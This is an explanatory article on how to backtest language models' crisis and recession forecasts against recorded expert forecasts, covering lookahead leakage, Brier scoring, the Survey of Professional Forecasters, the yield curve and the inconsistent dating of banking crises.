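# Backtesting AI crisis prediction against the record of expert forecasts

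## What a backtest is and why crises and language models strain it

A backtest runs a forecasting method as of a past date and scores the forecasts against what then happened. Fund managers backtest trading rules, and economists backtest models of growth and inflation. In the last few years, researchers have started to backtest large language models such as ChatGPT and Claude, which are neural networks trained on text. They want to learn, among other things, whether these models can foresee economic crises. Such crises are rare and severe, and include banking crises, currency crises and recessions, in which a country's output falls.

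A person's claim to have predicted the 2008 crisis can be checked against their earlier articles and interviews, though reputations often rest on weaker evidence. *Economist who called the 2008 crash says the AI bubble has "less than a year to go"* (Kitco News, 2026) lists among the Australian economist Steve Keen's credentials a 2010 vote in which readers of an economics journal named him the economist who had warned earliest and most clearly. Those readers already knew the outcome, and such a vote takes no account of warnings that came to nothing. An AI system built in 2026 has no record of earlier forecasts to check, because it did not exist in 2007. To test a company's claim that its system predicted the crisis, someone must run the system as though the date were, say, June 2007, record the forecast, and compare it with events and with what economists were forecasting that month.

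The clean alternative is a live test, on questions whose answers nobody knows yet. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) calls this the gold standard, but explains that researchers seldom wait for it because the answers can take months or years to arrive. Live tests suit events that happen every month. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026), for example, collects language models' estimates of economic indicators before each official release. Crises are much rarer. The United States has had six recessions since 1978, and at that rate a live test that needed ten would last about eighty years.

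### The ordinary backtest

For a statistical model, backtesting is an old and fairly mechanical procedure. In *Fake Date Tests*, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) describe training the model on data up to a period t, forecasting one or more periods ahead, then moving the boundary to t+1 and repeating. Say the first t is December 1990. The tester estimates the model using only figures up to that month and records its forecast of the chance of a recession within a year. The tester then moves to January 1991, re-estimates the model, records a new forecast, and continues this way to the present. Each of these past dates is a forecast date. Svetunkov (2025) warns in *Rolling Origin* that with a single forecast date, one outlier or sudden shift in the series may make a poor model look better than a good one.

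A model of this sort consists of its equations, its estimated coefficients and the figures that the tester feeds in. The coefficients come from data up to t and the figures stop at t, so neither contains information about t+1. When the date moves, the tester replaces the old coefficients.

*Learning to Detect Recessions from Pseudo-out-of-sample Tests* (Michaillat, 2025) backtests an algorithm for detecting recessions that have just begun. This is easier than predicting them, but the backtest works the same way. The paper puts the algorithm in the position of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) committee that officially dates US recessions, as of the committee's creation in January 1978. The algorithm receives unemployment and job vacancy rates from April 1929 to December 1977. It builds many candidate warning rules from them and keeps only those that would have flagged every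 past recession with no false signal.

Many rules survive, so the algorithm runs a smaller backtest inside the larger one. Each of 34 selection methods picks from the rules that were perfect on data up to December 1972, and the algorithm checks which pick did best on the recession of 1973–75. It then applies the winning method to all the data up to 1977 and uses the resulting rule to watch for recessions from January 1978. In January 1985, after the recessions of the early 1980s, it adds seven more years of data and chooses again.

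Even here, a backtest can suffer from leakage, which is when information from after the forecast date reaches the forecast by any route. Some routes are technical. *Agentic Trading* (2026) lists the centred moving average, which smooths June's figure by averaging it with July's, and shuffling a time series before splitting it into training and test data. The researcher's own knowledge is another route. Michaillat acknowledges that he had seen the full history before he started on the paper. Someone who knows how sharply unemployment rose in 2008 may well think to include it in the model, and careful re-estimation doesn't remove that influence.

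Using artificial intelligence does not by itself invalidate a backtest. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, describes a deep-learning model that Antonio Coppola and Christopher Clayton built on 14 years of data about financial holdings. They trained it on data ending in 2019 and tested it on trading during the 2020 crash, so the training data ended before the event began, as a backtest requires.

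### What changes with a language model

The procedure breaks down for a language model at the step where the tester re-estimates the model. The developer trains a language model once on an enormous body of text, adjusts it further, and then fixes its weights, the numbers that hold whatever it has learned. A model trained in 2025 has learned from the newspapers of both 2007 and 2009. Writing "today is June 2007" at the top of the question does not change the weights, so they still hold whatever the model learned from 2009.

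*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) gives a small example of the problem. In July 2020, Kodak's shares soared on news of a loan to make drug ingredients. The training text probably includes both the announcement and the next day's reports of the surge, so a model that forecasts Kodak's shares from the announcement may only be recalling what happened. The problem is probably worse for Lehman Brothers, which has been the subject of eighteen years of books, hearings and anniversary articles. Li, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, call backtests of language models unreliable whenever the training data include the events under test. Many researchers instruct the model to use nothing from after the forecast date, but Eliseev and Seleznev cite evidence that this may not stop the leak.

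In principle the tester could train a new language model for every forecast date, and people have done so on a small scale. *DatedGPT* (2026) is a series of such dated models, one per year, each trained from scratch on about 100 billion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The cost of training rises quickly with model size. All the dated models that Eliseev and Seleznev knew of were several orders of magnitude smaller than modern language models, and therefore weaker. A backtest that uses dated models therefore tests a weaker forecaster than the one the company announced.

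A language model is closer to a person than to an equation here, because it cannot forget outcomes it has already learned. *Backtesting with LLMs*, a post by the AI forecasting company FutureSearch, points out that a human trader cannot say what he would have done before the 2016 Brexit vote, because he cannot forget the result. Investors therefore judge traders on their live records, and the post gives Warren Buffett as an example of someone who "has never been backtested".

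An easy precaution is to test a model only on events after its knowledge cutoff, the date when its training data ends according to its developer. That date can be ambiguous. Anthropic's *Models overview* gives two cutoffs for each model. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the "reliable knowledge cutoff", up to which the model's knowledge is most extensive, is August 2025, while the "training data cutoff" is January 2026. A tester who used the earlier date would treat five months covered by the training data as unseen. Paleka and colleagues and Eliseev and Seleznev both consider the model's release date a safer boundary, since fixed weights cannot contain information about events after release. But that leaves only months of events to test on, which excludes the 2008 crisis.

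### Counting and scoring

A backtest also needs an agreed scoring method, and weather forecasters did most of the early work on scoring. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, a body of weather scientists, sorts yes-or-no forecasts into four boxes. Applied to crises, a hit is a crisis that was forecast and happened, a miss is a crisis that happened without a forecast, and a false alarm is a forecast crisis that did not happen. The fourth box holds cases where no crisis was forecast and none happened, and it is by far the fullest when crises are rare.

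A forecaster's correct predictions prove little unless we also count its false alarms. Paul Samuelson joked in 1966 that Wall Street's indexes had predicted nine of the last five recessions. *Οι δυσοίωνες προβλέψεις για τις αγορές και το μέλλον της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* (Κόλλιας, 2026), a Greek article on today's markets, repeats the line. Taken literally, the joke means that the indexes predicted all five recessions but also gave four false alarms, so 44% of their warnings were wrong.

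A high share of correct forecasts also doesn't prove much, because of the base rate, which is how often the event happens. According to the NBER's *US Business Cycle Expansions and Contractions*, the average US recession between 1945 and 2020 lasted 10.3 months and the average expansion 64.2 months, so the country was in recession about 14% of the time. Someone who declared every month that there was no recession would have been right about 86% of the time but would have missed every recession.

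Forecasts that come as probabilities need a score of their own. The usual one is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome. For N forecasts, where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

- The forecaster gave 70% and the event happened: (0.70 − 1)² = 0.09.
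- The forecaster gave 70% and the event did not happen: (0.70 − 0)² = 0.49.

A lower Brier score is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, one who is always certain and always wrong scores 1, and one who answers 50% every time scores 0.25 whatever happens. Brier (1950) introduced the score in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, adding up the squared errors for rain and for no rain separately. His version therefore runs from 0 to 2 and, for yes-or-no events, is exactly twice as large, so it is worth checking which version each study uses before comparing their scores.

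The score rewards honest forecasts. If a forecaster believes the chance of a crisis is q but announces p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The second term does not depend on p, and the first is smallest when p equals q, so exaggerating towards zero or one worsens the expected score, as does hedging towards the middle.

The Brier score also provides a baseline for a forecaster with no skill. Brier showed that a forecaster who cannot tell one occasion from another does best by stating the base rate every time. If 14% of months are in recession, this scores about 0.12, while answering 0% every time scores about 0.14. That small gap shrinks further for rarer events, so a low Brier score for crisis forecasts may only reflect how rare crises are. In a backtest, the base rate must come from data before the forecast date, because a rate computed over the whole period includes information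 from the future.

### Three difficulties

Backtesting language models on crises raises three difficulties. The most obvious is leaked knowledge, where the model has already learned the outcome in training. This is hard to detect from the answers alone. A model can justify a warning about 2008 entirely with facts that were public in 2007, such as falling house prices and rising mortgage defaults, and still have picked those facts out of hundreds of others because its training data covered the crisis.

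Even if the model knew nothing about later events, the documents and the lists of crises would still contain hindsight. Web pages change without changing their dates, and search engines rank old pages by what matters now. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" among pages from before December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's virology institute. Economic figures also change. Michaillat recalls that the output data published in January 2002 gave no clear sign of a recession, whereas the revised data at the end of that year showed three straight quarters of decline in 2001. Crisis dates can be set even later. The NBER's committee announced in December 2008 that a recession had begun that January. Anyone writing test questions today also knows which scares became crises and which have been forgotten.

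The third difficulty is that there are few cases. Yaser Abu-Mostafa, a specialist in machine learning, told Caltech that there have not been enough crashes like that of 2008 to train a model to recognise what leads up to them. The shortage also makes models hard to test. Michaillat's data series cover 15 US recessions since 1929, more than most economic data do, and his algorithm tries 95,832 ways of filtering and combining the series. Of these, 1,028 yield a rule that separates recessions from other periods without error. These rules cannot all be equally good at detecting the next recession, though none of them makes an error on the past ones. Similarly, if a developer tries enough versions of an AI system on the same few crises, one version will appear to predict crises well, even if only by chance.

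### Why compare with experts

A Brier score of 0.10 means little unless we know how hard the questions were. Weather scientists call accuracy relative to a reference forecast "skill". The base rate is the weakest reference worth using. Recorded professional forecasts, made on the same date about the same event, are a better reference because they show how much an informed person could have foreseen at the time. They are also what a finance ministry or bank would rely on without the AI system. Because the experts made them before the event, they cannot have been influenced by anything that happened afterwards.

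Usable records of this kind go back more than half a century. The *Survey of Professional Forecasters* began in 1968 under the American Statistical Association and the NBER, and the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia has run it since 1990. The bank publishes each economist's answers under an identification number. Every quarter, the forecasters estimate the probability that real GDP, a country's output adjusted for price changes, will fall in the current quarter and in each of the next four. The bank's *The Anxious Index* tracks the probability of a fall in the quarter after the survey. It stood at 32% in February 2001, and the NBER later dated the start of a recession to March.

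The comparison is only fair if the AI system answers the same question as the experts. According to the Philadelphia Fed's *Frequently Asked Questions* page, the survey asks for the probability that output will fall in a given quarter, not the probability of a recession, and the two can differ. Leakage can also inflate the AI system's score but not the experts'. Because the experts have missed most recessions, even a small leak may be enough to put a model ahead of them.

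## The expert record that an AI system has to beat

An, Jalles and Loungani (2018), in *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?*, counted how often economists foresaw the recessions of 1992 to 2014 in 63 countries, 29 advanced and 34 emerging. They defined a recession as any calendar year in which a country's output fell. Their data cover 1,306 country-years (one country in one year), of which 153, or about 12%, were recessions.

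For each country-year they looked up two growth forecasts. One is the consensus forecast, an average published by Consensus Economics, a firm that polls private forecasters every month or two. The other comes from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), where two of the three authors worked. The IMF publishes its forecasts each April and October, so they compared the two sources at four dates, two in the year before and two in the year itself. They counted a forecast of negative growth as a prediction of recession.

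| Forecast made in | Recessions foreseen, of 153 (private / IMF) | False alarms (private / IMF) | Average overestimate of growth in recession years, in percentage points (private / IMF) |
|---|---|---|---|
| April of the year before | 5 / 6 | 8 / 14 | 5.85 / 5.85 |
| October of the year before | 14 / 17 | 18 / 11 | 4.82 / 5.15 |
| April of the recession year | 84 / 81 | 27 / 24 | 2.01 / 1.94 |
| October of the recession year | 118 / 113 | 33 / 27 | 0.41 / 0.52 |

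In April of the year before, private forecasters predicted 5 of the 153 recessions and gave 8 false alarms. Someone who never forecast a recession would have been right in 1,153 cases, against the forecasters' 1,150. All five correct predictions were for 2008 or later. Of the 70 earlier recessions, the consensus forecast had predicted none by the previous April and one by the previous October. On average, forecasters expected growth of about 3% in years when output fell. In January 2008 they forecast roughly the same growth for the United States in 2009, when output fell by nearly 3%.

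By October of the recession year, private forecasters had predicted 118 of the 153 recessions, with 33 false alarms. In many of the false alarms, forecast growth was just below zero and actual growth just above it. But by October, forecasters have already seen figures for much of the year, so they are partly adding up known data. A company could truthfully announce that its AI system had predicted 77% of recessions even if it had done no better than these forecasters, so a hit rate means little without the forecast date.

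At the April date, forecasters missed 45 of the 70 recessions before 2008 and 24 of the 83 from 2008 on. Much of the improvement probably comes from 2009, which had 40 of the 153 recessions. By April of that year, Lehman Brothers had been bankrupt for seven months.

The IMF's record is almost the same as the private forecasters', and the errors of the two have a correlation above 0.9. In the October before the target year, the private consensus forecast was more accurate than the IMF's in 47 of 63 countries, but the difference was statistically significant in only 14 of them. The IMF did better in the other 16, significantly so in 3. A tester can therefore use whichever forecasts are easier to get. If an AI system beats one, also beating the other adds little evidence of its skill, because the two mostly make the same mistakes in the same years.

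### Why forecasters miss recessions

An and colleagues suggest several explanations for why economists miss recessions, but do not claim to know the cause. The question matters for a backtest because only some of these reasons would also hold back an AI system.

Forecasters may fail to predict recessions because they lack the necessary information. Economic data arrive late and are often poor, economic models handle extreme events badly, and some recessions follow shocks, such as political crises, that nobody can predict. An and colleagues tested one version of this idea by excluding recessions that followed a currency or debt crisis. Forecasts for the remaining recessions were about as bad, so sudden financial crises do not account for the failure.

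Forecasters may also have weak incentives to warn. A false recession warning may hurt an economist's reputation more than a correct one would help it, and missing a recession that everyone else also missed does little harm.

Or forecasters may revise too slowly. The economist William Nordhaus argued in 1987 that "people tend to smooth their forecasts too much", taking in bad news gradually. His test is that if forecasters use all the available news at once, one revision should not help to predict the next. An and colleagues found that revisions did help to predict later ones. When the consensus forecast fell by one point between October and April, it fell on average by another 0.35 points between April and October. For the IMF the figure was 0.21.

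In recession years, however, this link shrank to about 0.09 for the consensus forecast, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Forecasts in those years fell about 1.6 points more between April and October than in other years. This looks more like forecasters reacting to new information than being slow to act on bad news they already had, though the estimate is imprecise.

An and colleagues also looked at booms, which they defined as years when a country's growth was more than one standard deviation above its average. Forecasters missed the 175 booms in much the same way as recessions. Their forecasts started at the usual figure, began to move in the middle of the year before, and were still about 1.5 points too low in December of the boom year. Fear of wrongly predicting a recession cannot explain this. An and colleagues take the result as some support for missing information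 over weak incentives, and as a hint that forecasters revise slowly. The result can't separate missing information from slow revision, because either would make forecasters miss booms as well as recessions. It doesn't quite rule out incentives either, since an economist who dislikes standing apart from colleagues would also avoid forecasting a boom.

If economists missed recessions mainly because they lacked information, an AI system limited to what was available in April of the year before could not have known much either, and a backtest in which it predicts 60 of the 153 recessions points to leakage. If economists had the information but were too cautious or too slow to use it, an AI system could beat them without leakage, although a language model trained on their reports may have picked up their caution as well.

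### The Survey of Professional Forecasters

An and colleagues used forecasts of growth. For the United States, the *Survey of Professional Forecasters* (SPF) also provides a long record of stated probabilities. The panel's probability that output will fall in the next quarter is called the "anxious index", after a term that the *New York Times* reporter David Leonhardt used in 2002. According to the Philadelphia Fed's *Data Files*, the question was about gross national product until 1992 and has been about gross domestic product since.

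The Philadelphia Fed sends panellists the questionnaire on the day the government publishes its first estimate of the previous quarter's output, and they have about ten days to reply. The bank records the deadlines but not the day each panellist answered, so the deadline is the sensible forecast date for an AI system being compared with the panel. The system should receive that first estimate of output and none of the later revisions.

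The table below compares the panel's recession probability around the start of each recession with its highest later reading. The peaks up to 2009 come from Scavette's *Are We in a Recession?* (2014), a Philadelphia Fed study that uses the probability for the current quarter. The early readings for 1990 and 2008 come from Rekenthaler's Morningstar column *Can Economists Help Investors Avoid Recessions?* and The Bond Buyer's *Philly Fed Forecasters See Much Weaker Growth* (2008). The 2020 figures come from February and May posts on the blog EconomicGreenfield. The 32% for February 2001 is the Philadelphia Fed's own figure. The early readings for the other four recessions come from *Waiting nervously for the Anxious Index* by the fund manager Liow, who compared the index with every recession since the survey began.

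| Recession began | Anxious index around the start | Highest probability given to a fall in the current quarter |
|---|---|---|
| December 1969 | no clear early warning | 62% |
| November 1973 | no clear early warning | 89% |
| January 1980 | clearly raised in the second half of 1979 | 84% |
| July 1981 | no clear early warning | 86% |
| July 1990 | 17.9% in August 1990 | 86% |
| March 2001 | 32% in February 2001 | 82% |
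| December 2007 | 43% in February 2008 | 94% |
| February 2020 | 14.9% in February 2020 | 98% |

The panel is good at recognising a recession once it has begun. Scavette found that the average probability for the current quarter was about 60% in recessions and 12% at other times. The country was never in recession in the 131 quarters when the probability was 20% or lower, and it was in recession in 17 of the 22 quarters when the probability was above 50%. Although this is not prediction, it is useful because the NBER's committee takes months to announce that a recession has begun.

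The anxious index does much worse as a warning. Liow thinks the panel gave a significant early signal only once, in the second half of 1979, and calls that an easy forecast. Oil prices had soared, as they had before the recession of the mid-1970s, and the new chairman of the Federal Reserve had made clear he would fight inflation. Rekenthaler counted a warning each time the index rose above 30%, ignoring repeats. Eight of the ten warnings up to 2024 matched a recession, but most of those came after the recession had started. The other two, in 1988 and 2022, were false alarms. When he lowered the threshold to 20%, the index gave earlier warnings of the recessions that began in 1980 and 2007, but also several more false alarms.

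The panel did not foresee the recession of 2020. The Philadelphia Fed's *First Quarter 2020 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2020), released on February 14, reported a stronger outlook for the year than three months before, with the 37 forecasters expecting growth of 2.0%. The NBER later dated the start of the recession to February. In the previous survey, the panel had put the chance of a fall in output at 18.1% for the first quarter of 2020 and 20.8% for the second (Philadelphia Fed, 2019). By February it had lowered the second-quarter figure to 14.9%.

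Other professionals did no better. In the *Wall Street Journal*'s February 2020 survey, which EconomicGreenfield (2020) excerpted, economists gave an average chance of 25.6% that a recession would start within twelve months, and only 10.8% of them expected one to start that year. Chemical Processing (2020) reported that 13% of the panel of the National Association for Business Economics expected a recession in 2020. Someone following the news from Wuhan closely might have given a higher probability. Still, if an AI system in a backtest gives a 70% chance of recession in early February 2020, the tester should check whether later information leaked into the system before crediting the forecast.

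By May the panel put the chance of a fall in the current quarter at 98.1%. It also put the chance of a further fall in the next quarter at 43.8%, although the NBER later decided that the recession had ended in April. Liow found that the index was also late at the end of earlier recessions, when it was highest for the quarter after the recession had finished.

Two and a half years later the panel made the opposite mistake. In the last quarter of 2022 the anxious index stood at 47.2%, higher than in February 2001 or February 2008. Yardeni QuickTakes, an investment newsletter, remarked at the time that a recession in 2023 would be the most widely anticipated on record, but none came. A backtest that includes only the dates of real recessions would leave out this false alarm, when an AI system could have beaten the experts by giving a lower probability.

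### How far ahead the panel can see

Lahiri and Wang (2006), in *Evaluating Probability Forecasts*, scored the panel's average probabilities from late 1968 to the middle of 2004. Output fell in 20 quarters of that period, about 14% of them. They used a skill score, which compares the panel's Brier score with the score of someone who states the base rate every time:

$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{\text{Brier score of the panel}}{\text{Brier score of the base rate}}$$

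A perfect forecaster has a skill of 1, and one no better than the base rate has a skill of 0. Lahiri and Wang also asked how many false alarms a user would have to accept to catch 90% of the quarters in which output fell.

| Quarter being forecast | Skill | Average probability when output fell | Average probability when it did not | Quiet quarters with a false alarm, if 90% of falls are caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
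| Current | 0.36 | 56% | 14% | 16% |
| Next | 0.19 | 38% | 16% | 19% |
| Two ahead | 0.05 | 26% | 17% | 64% |
| Three ahead | 0.00 | 19% | 17% | 81% |
| Four ahead | −0.05 | 18% | 18% | 91% |

Four quarters ahead, the panel gave an average probability of 18% whether or not output was going to fall. Catching nine in ten falls at that distance would have meant false alarms in 91% of the quarters when output did not fall. That figure is a share of quiet quarters, whereas the 44% in Samuelson's joke is a share of warnings, and studies do not always specify which of the two they report as the false alarm rate. Lahiri and Wang conclude that the limit for forecasts of this kind is about two quarters.

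Their base rate of 14% comes from data for the whole period, and they acknowledge that a forecaster at the time would have needed considerable knowledge to state it. The panel might look a little better against a base rate calculated only from earlier data.

The panel passed the usual calibration test at every forecast horizon, including those at which it had no skill. A forecaster is well calibrated if output falls in about 20% of the quarters to which they give a 20% chance of a fall, and so on for other probabilities. Someone who states the base rate every quarter passes easily. We therefore learn very little from a company's claim that its AI system's recession probabilities are well calibrated unless we also know whether those probabilities were higher before recessions than at other times.

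The panel has not become noticeably bolder in its distant forecasts since. According to EconomicGreenfield's *Philadelphia Fed* (2026), in March 2026 the panel put the chance of a fall in output at 17.8% for the current quarter and 23.6% for four quarters ahead. In February 2020, when the recession was already beginning, the figures were 12.5% and 25.7%. In quiet times the panel's estimates seem to rise towards 25% for more distant quarters, well above the share of quarters in which output has fallen.

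Lahiri and Wang suspect that this may be close to the best the panel can do. Reliable early signs may not exist, and a government that sees a recession coming can act to prevent it. Forecasters also get slow and unclear feedback, because the output figures arrive late and then change. But the panel seems to have made too little use of one early sign that economists had long known about.

### The yield curve against the panel

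The yield spread is the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates. It is normally positive because lenders want a higher rate for lending for longer. It turns negative when short-term rates are high and investors expect the central bank to cut them, which central banks usually do when the economy weakens.

Rudebusch and Williams (2008), in *Forecasting Recessions*, compared the SPF with an equation that has the yield spread as its only predictor. Their model, a probit, has this general form:

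$$P(\text{output falls in quarter } t) = \Phi(a + b\,S_{t-h})$$

Here S is the yield spread h quarters earlier, a and b are numbers estimated from past data, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. Because b is negative, a lower spread gives a higher probability. Rudebusch and Williams ran an ordinary backtest of the model, using only the data available at each forecast date. It predicted recessions a few quarters ahead better than the professional forecasters did.

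They rightly call this a puzzle, since researchers had been publishing evidence about the yield curve for over twenty years and anyone can look up the spread on any day. The finding also counts against the idea that forecasters simply lacked information. At three or four quarters ahead, where Lahiri and Wang found no skill at all, the spread was useful and available, but the panel gave it too little weight.

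The result has held up reasonably well. Croushore and Marsten (2014), in *The Continuing Power of the Yield Spread in Forecasting Recessions*, repeated the comparison with the 2007–09 recession included, with different start and end dates, and with other measures of actual output. They reached the same conclusion each time. Coe and Vahey (2025), in *Reassessing the Predictive Power of the Yield Spread for Recessions*, extended it through 2023 and found that both the spread and an index of financial conditions do relatively well at the survey's longer horizons. Throughout 2023, the last year of their data, short-term rates stayed above long-term ones, but no recession followed, so the equation gave a false alarm, as the panel did.

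Choosing the yield curve as a predictor involves some hindsight. Most of the evidence for it dates from the late 1980s onwards, so an economist who uses it to "predict" the 1973 recession is relying on a measure that became popular partly because it would have worked in 1973.

The same goes for a more recent model in Furno and Giannone's *Nowcasting Recession Risk* (2024), which uses a business survey and an index of financial stress to estimate each month whether the United States or the euro area is in recession. On data that include 2020, the model recognises downturns about as well as the SPF and is better at recognising expansions. Because official recession dates come out late, Furno and Giannone estimated the model at each date only on data at least two years old. But the European Central Bank introduced the stress index in 2012 and calculated it backwards to 1980, so its designers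 knew what financial stress had looked like in 2008, which the SPF panel of 2007 did not.

A convincing result four quarters ahead would require an AI system to beat the yield-curve equation as well as the SPF. The SPF forecasters did no better than the base rate at that distance, and the equation can beat them with a single input.

### A growth forecast is a different benchmark from a probability

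In February 2008, two months into the recession, the SPF panel forecast growth of 0.7% in the current quarter and 1.3% in the next, according to The Bond Buyer. It also put the chance that output would fall at 47% for the current quarter and 43% for the next. The panel missed the recession under the rule that An and colleagues applied, which counts only forecasts of negative growth, even though its probabilities were a strong warning.

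The answers differ because a growth forecast describes the middle of the range of possible outcomes, and a recession usually lies towards the edge. Suppose a forecaster expects growth of 2% and thinks the outcome will probably be within two points of that (a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2). The chance that output falls is then about 16%. It rises to 31% if the growth forecast drops to 1%, and reaches 50% only when the forecast is zero. So a forecaster who reports growth honestly will not predict a fall until a fall seems more likely than not, which hardly ever happens a year ahead. According to a George Washington University analysis of the SPF, the panel's average growth forecast for a year ahead was never negative.

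In April of the year before each of the 148 recessions they missed, private forecasters may therefore have thought there was, say, a 20% chance of one. Their forecasts of 3% growth suggest that they were not very worried, but the figures do not show how likely they thought a recession was.

Growth forecasts provide a large sample, covering 63 countries and 153 recessions. For a fair comparison, the tester should have the AI system forecast growth for the same country and year, on the same date, and compare the errors. Comparing the system's yes-or-no recession predictions with the sign of the consensus forecast could mislead. A system that predicts a recession whenever it estimates a 20% chance will catch many more recessions than forecasters who in effect wait for 50%, and will raise many more false alarms. Most of the difference would come from the threshold, and it could appear even if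 the system had no information the forecasters lacked.

Turning the consensus forecast into a probability of 0% or 100% is no fairer. A forecaster who privately thought the chance of a recession was 30% but predicted positive growth would be scored as having said 0%. If the recession came, the forecaster's Brier score would be 1 instead of 0.49, the score of an AI system that was allowed to report 30%.

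The SPF's probabilities allow a direct comparison, because a tester can ask the AI system the same question the panel answered, about the same quarter, and compare Brier scores. But the survey covers only one country, which has had eight recessions since it began. The European Central Bank's survey adds another economy, but its record is shorter.

The benchmarks also count different events as recessions. An and colleagues count by calendar year, so they list only two US recessions, in 2008 and 2009. They omit the 2001 recession because output rose over that year as a whole. An AI system that predicted the 2001 recession in a backtest would score a false alarm against their list and a hit against the other benchmark.

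Finally, the result of a backtest depends on whether the AI system is compared with individual experts or with their average. The SPF figures above are panel averages, and Scavette notes that economists have long regarded the average of many forecasts as better than the individual forecasts. An AI system can easily do better than the typical panellist and still do worse than the panel average. The Philadelphia Fed publishes the individual answers, so a tester can make both comparisons, and a company that claims its system forecasts "as well as experts" should say which one it made.

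## Choosing and dating the crises without hindsight

Scoring a backtest requires a list of past crises and their dates, which economists compile after the event. Some of this hindsight is harmless, because the scoring can use the best information available today. But if later knowledge influences the choice of test dates, the start date of each crisis or the wording of the questions, an AI system can score well without having foreseen anything.

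### How late recessions become official

Most US studies take their recession dates from the NBER's committee. The NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Procedure* describes a recession as a significant decline in economic activity that spreads across the economy and lasts more than a few months. The committee looks at incomes, employment, industrial production and sales as well as GDP, and does not use the popular rule of two consecutive quarters of falling output. It made an exception to the duration criterion for the 2020 recession, which lasted only two months.

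Petrosky-Nadeau, Sung and Wilson (2026) report in *Do Vibes Predict Recessions?* that since the committee's announcements began in 1979, they have come on average about seven months after a recession starts and about fifteen months after it ends. In November 2001 the NBER announced that a recession had begun in March. In July 2003 it announced that this recession had ended in November 2001, the month of the first announcement. The NBER announced the end of the 1980 recession in July 1981, the month it later chose as the start of the next one.

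A tester can score forecasts against the final dates, but the AI system has to see only dates that had been announced by the time of the forecast. If the prompt for October 2008 includes a table of past recessions, the last entry should be 2001, even though the country had been in recession for ten months. The same applies to a statistical model trained on months labelled "recession" or "no recession". There were no formal announcements before 1979, so for earlier forecast dates the tester has to work out what people believed from the writing of the time.

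### How the lists of banking crises differ

No committee dates banking crises, and the economists who list them disagree a good deal. Chaudron and de Haan found large and statistically significant differences between the three sets of dates that most research uses. Baron's *Identifying Banking Crises* compares seven lists for Germany. Together they include four crises since 1970, starting in 1974, 1977, 2003 and 2007–08, and only the last appears on more than two lists.

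Laeven and Valencia (2026), in *Systemic Banking Crises Database*, cover countries at all income levels. They count a banking crisis when the banks show significant distress and the government intervenes heavily, which means at least three of six measures:

- deposit freezes or bank holidays
- significant nationalisations
- significant guarantees of bank debts
- restructuring costs of at least 3% of GDP
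- emergency lending of at least 5% of banks' deposits and foreign liabilities
- asset purchases of at least 5% of GDP

Very severe losses, such as restructuring costs above 5% of GDP, are enough on their own for an episode to count as a crisis. Laeven and Valencia acknowledge that the thresholds rest on judgement.

Their list also changes after the event. The previous edition, *Systemic Banking Crises Database* (Laeven and Valencia, 2020), had 151 crises from 1970 to 2017, only four of which began in 2011 or later. The 2026 edition has 164. Eight of the 13 additions began between 2014 and 2016, years that the previous edition already covered, so the count for 2011 to 2017 has tripled. If an AI system had warned in 2014 of a banking crisis in Azerbaijan, the warning would count as a false alarm under the older edition and a hit under the newer one, which puts the cost of that crisis at 31%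 of GDP. Even within the new edition, the starting years for Angola, Ghana and the Republic of Congo differ between tables.

Some cases fall very close to the line. The 2026 edition leaves out Credit Suisse's failure in 2023, when the Swiss central bank's emergency lending reached 4.5% of the banking system's liabilities, but includes Switzerland in 2008 as a borderline case, with emergency lending of 4.6%. This may be because the government also spent 1.1% of GDP on its banks in 2008 and nothing in 2023.

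Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff's list, from their book *This Time Is Different* (2009), is broader than Laeven and Valencia's. It draws heavily on an earlier list that rests partly on what experts remembered. Romer and Romer's *New Evidence on the Impact of Financial Crises in Advanced Countries* (2015) compares the two lists for 24 advanced countries between 1970 and 2006. They share eight crises, and Reinhart and Rogoff's has another sixteen.

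Romer and Romer tried to avoid hindsight by relying on what observers wrote at the time. The OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, has published its *Economic Outlook* twice a year since 1967. They read its account of each country and rated the financial distress it described from 0 (none) to 15 (an extreme crisis). For the main episodes they checked their ratings against central banks' annual reports, IMF staff reports and the *Wall Street Journal*, and found broad agreement. The three approaches date several well-known crises quite differently:

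| Country | Reinhart and Rogoff | Laeven and Valencia | Romer and Romer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 1987–1993 | 1991–1993 | distress jumps in late 1991 |
| United States | 1984–1991 | 1988 only | 1990 to early 1992 |
| Japan | 1992–1997 | 1997–2001 | distress peaks in 1998 |
| Spain | from the late 1970s | 1977–1981 | no distress |

A system that warned in 1986 of a Norwegian banking crisis within two years would be credited with a hit under the first list and a false alarm under the other two. Romer and Romer suspect that people who compile lists afterwards "look a little harder for a financial crisis before a known severe recession", and that they may date the start of the crisis earlier than anyone could have seen it at the time.

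Relying on the OECD's reports has limits too. They never mentioned distress in Spain, although Laeven and Valencia put the cost of the country's bank rescues at 7.7% of GDP. Reports from the time are a better record of what people could see than of whether a crisis took place.

*Banking Crises without Panics* (Baron, Verner and Xiong, 2020) starts from bank share prices in 46 countries between 1870 and 2016. Its list includes an episode if bank shares fell by at least 30% and banks failed widely, or if depositors and other creditors withdrew their money in a panic. The list adds 27 crises to those in six earlier lists, such as Belgium in 1876 and Japan in 1922, and drops 53.

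One of the crises they dropped is Germany in 1977. They found no newspaper reports of unusual trouble at German banks that year, and bank shares had fallen by only 11.7%. Another is Italy in 1935, which Reinhart and Rogoff had taken from an earlier list, whose compilers had taken it from a 1991 paper. Italy's banking crisis began in 1930 and was largely over by 1935. Lists can repeat each other's errors, so a tester should not treat agreement between several of them as independent confirmation.

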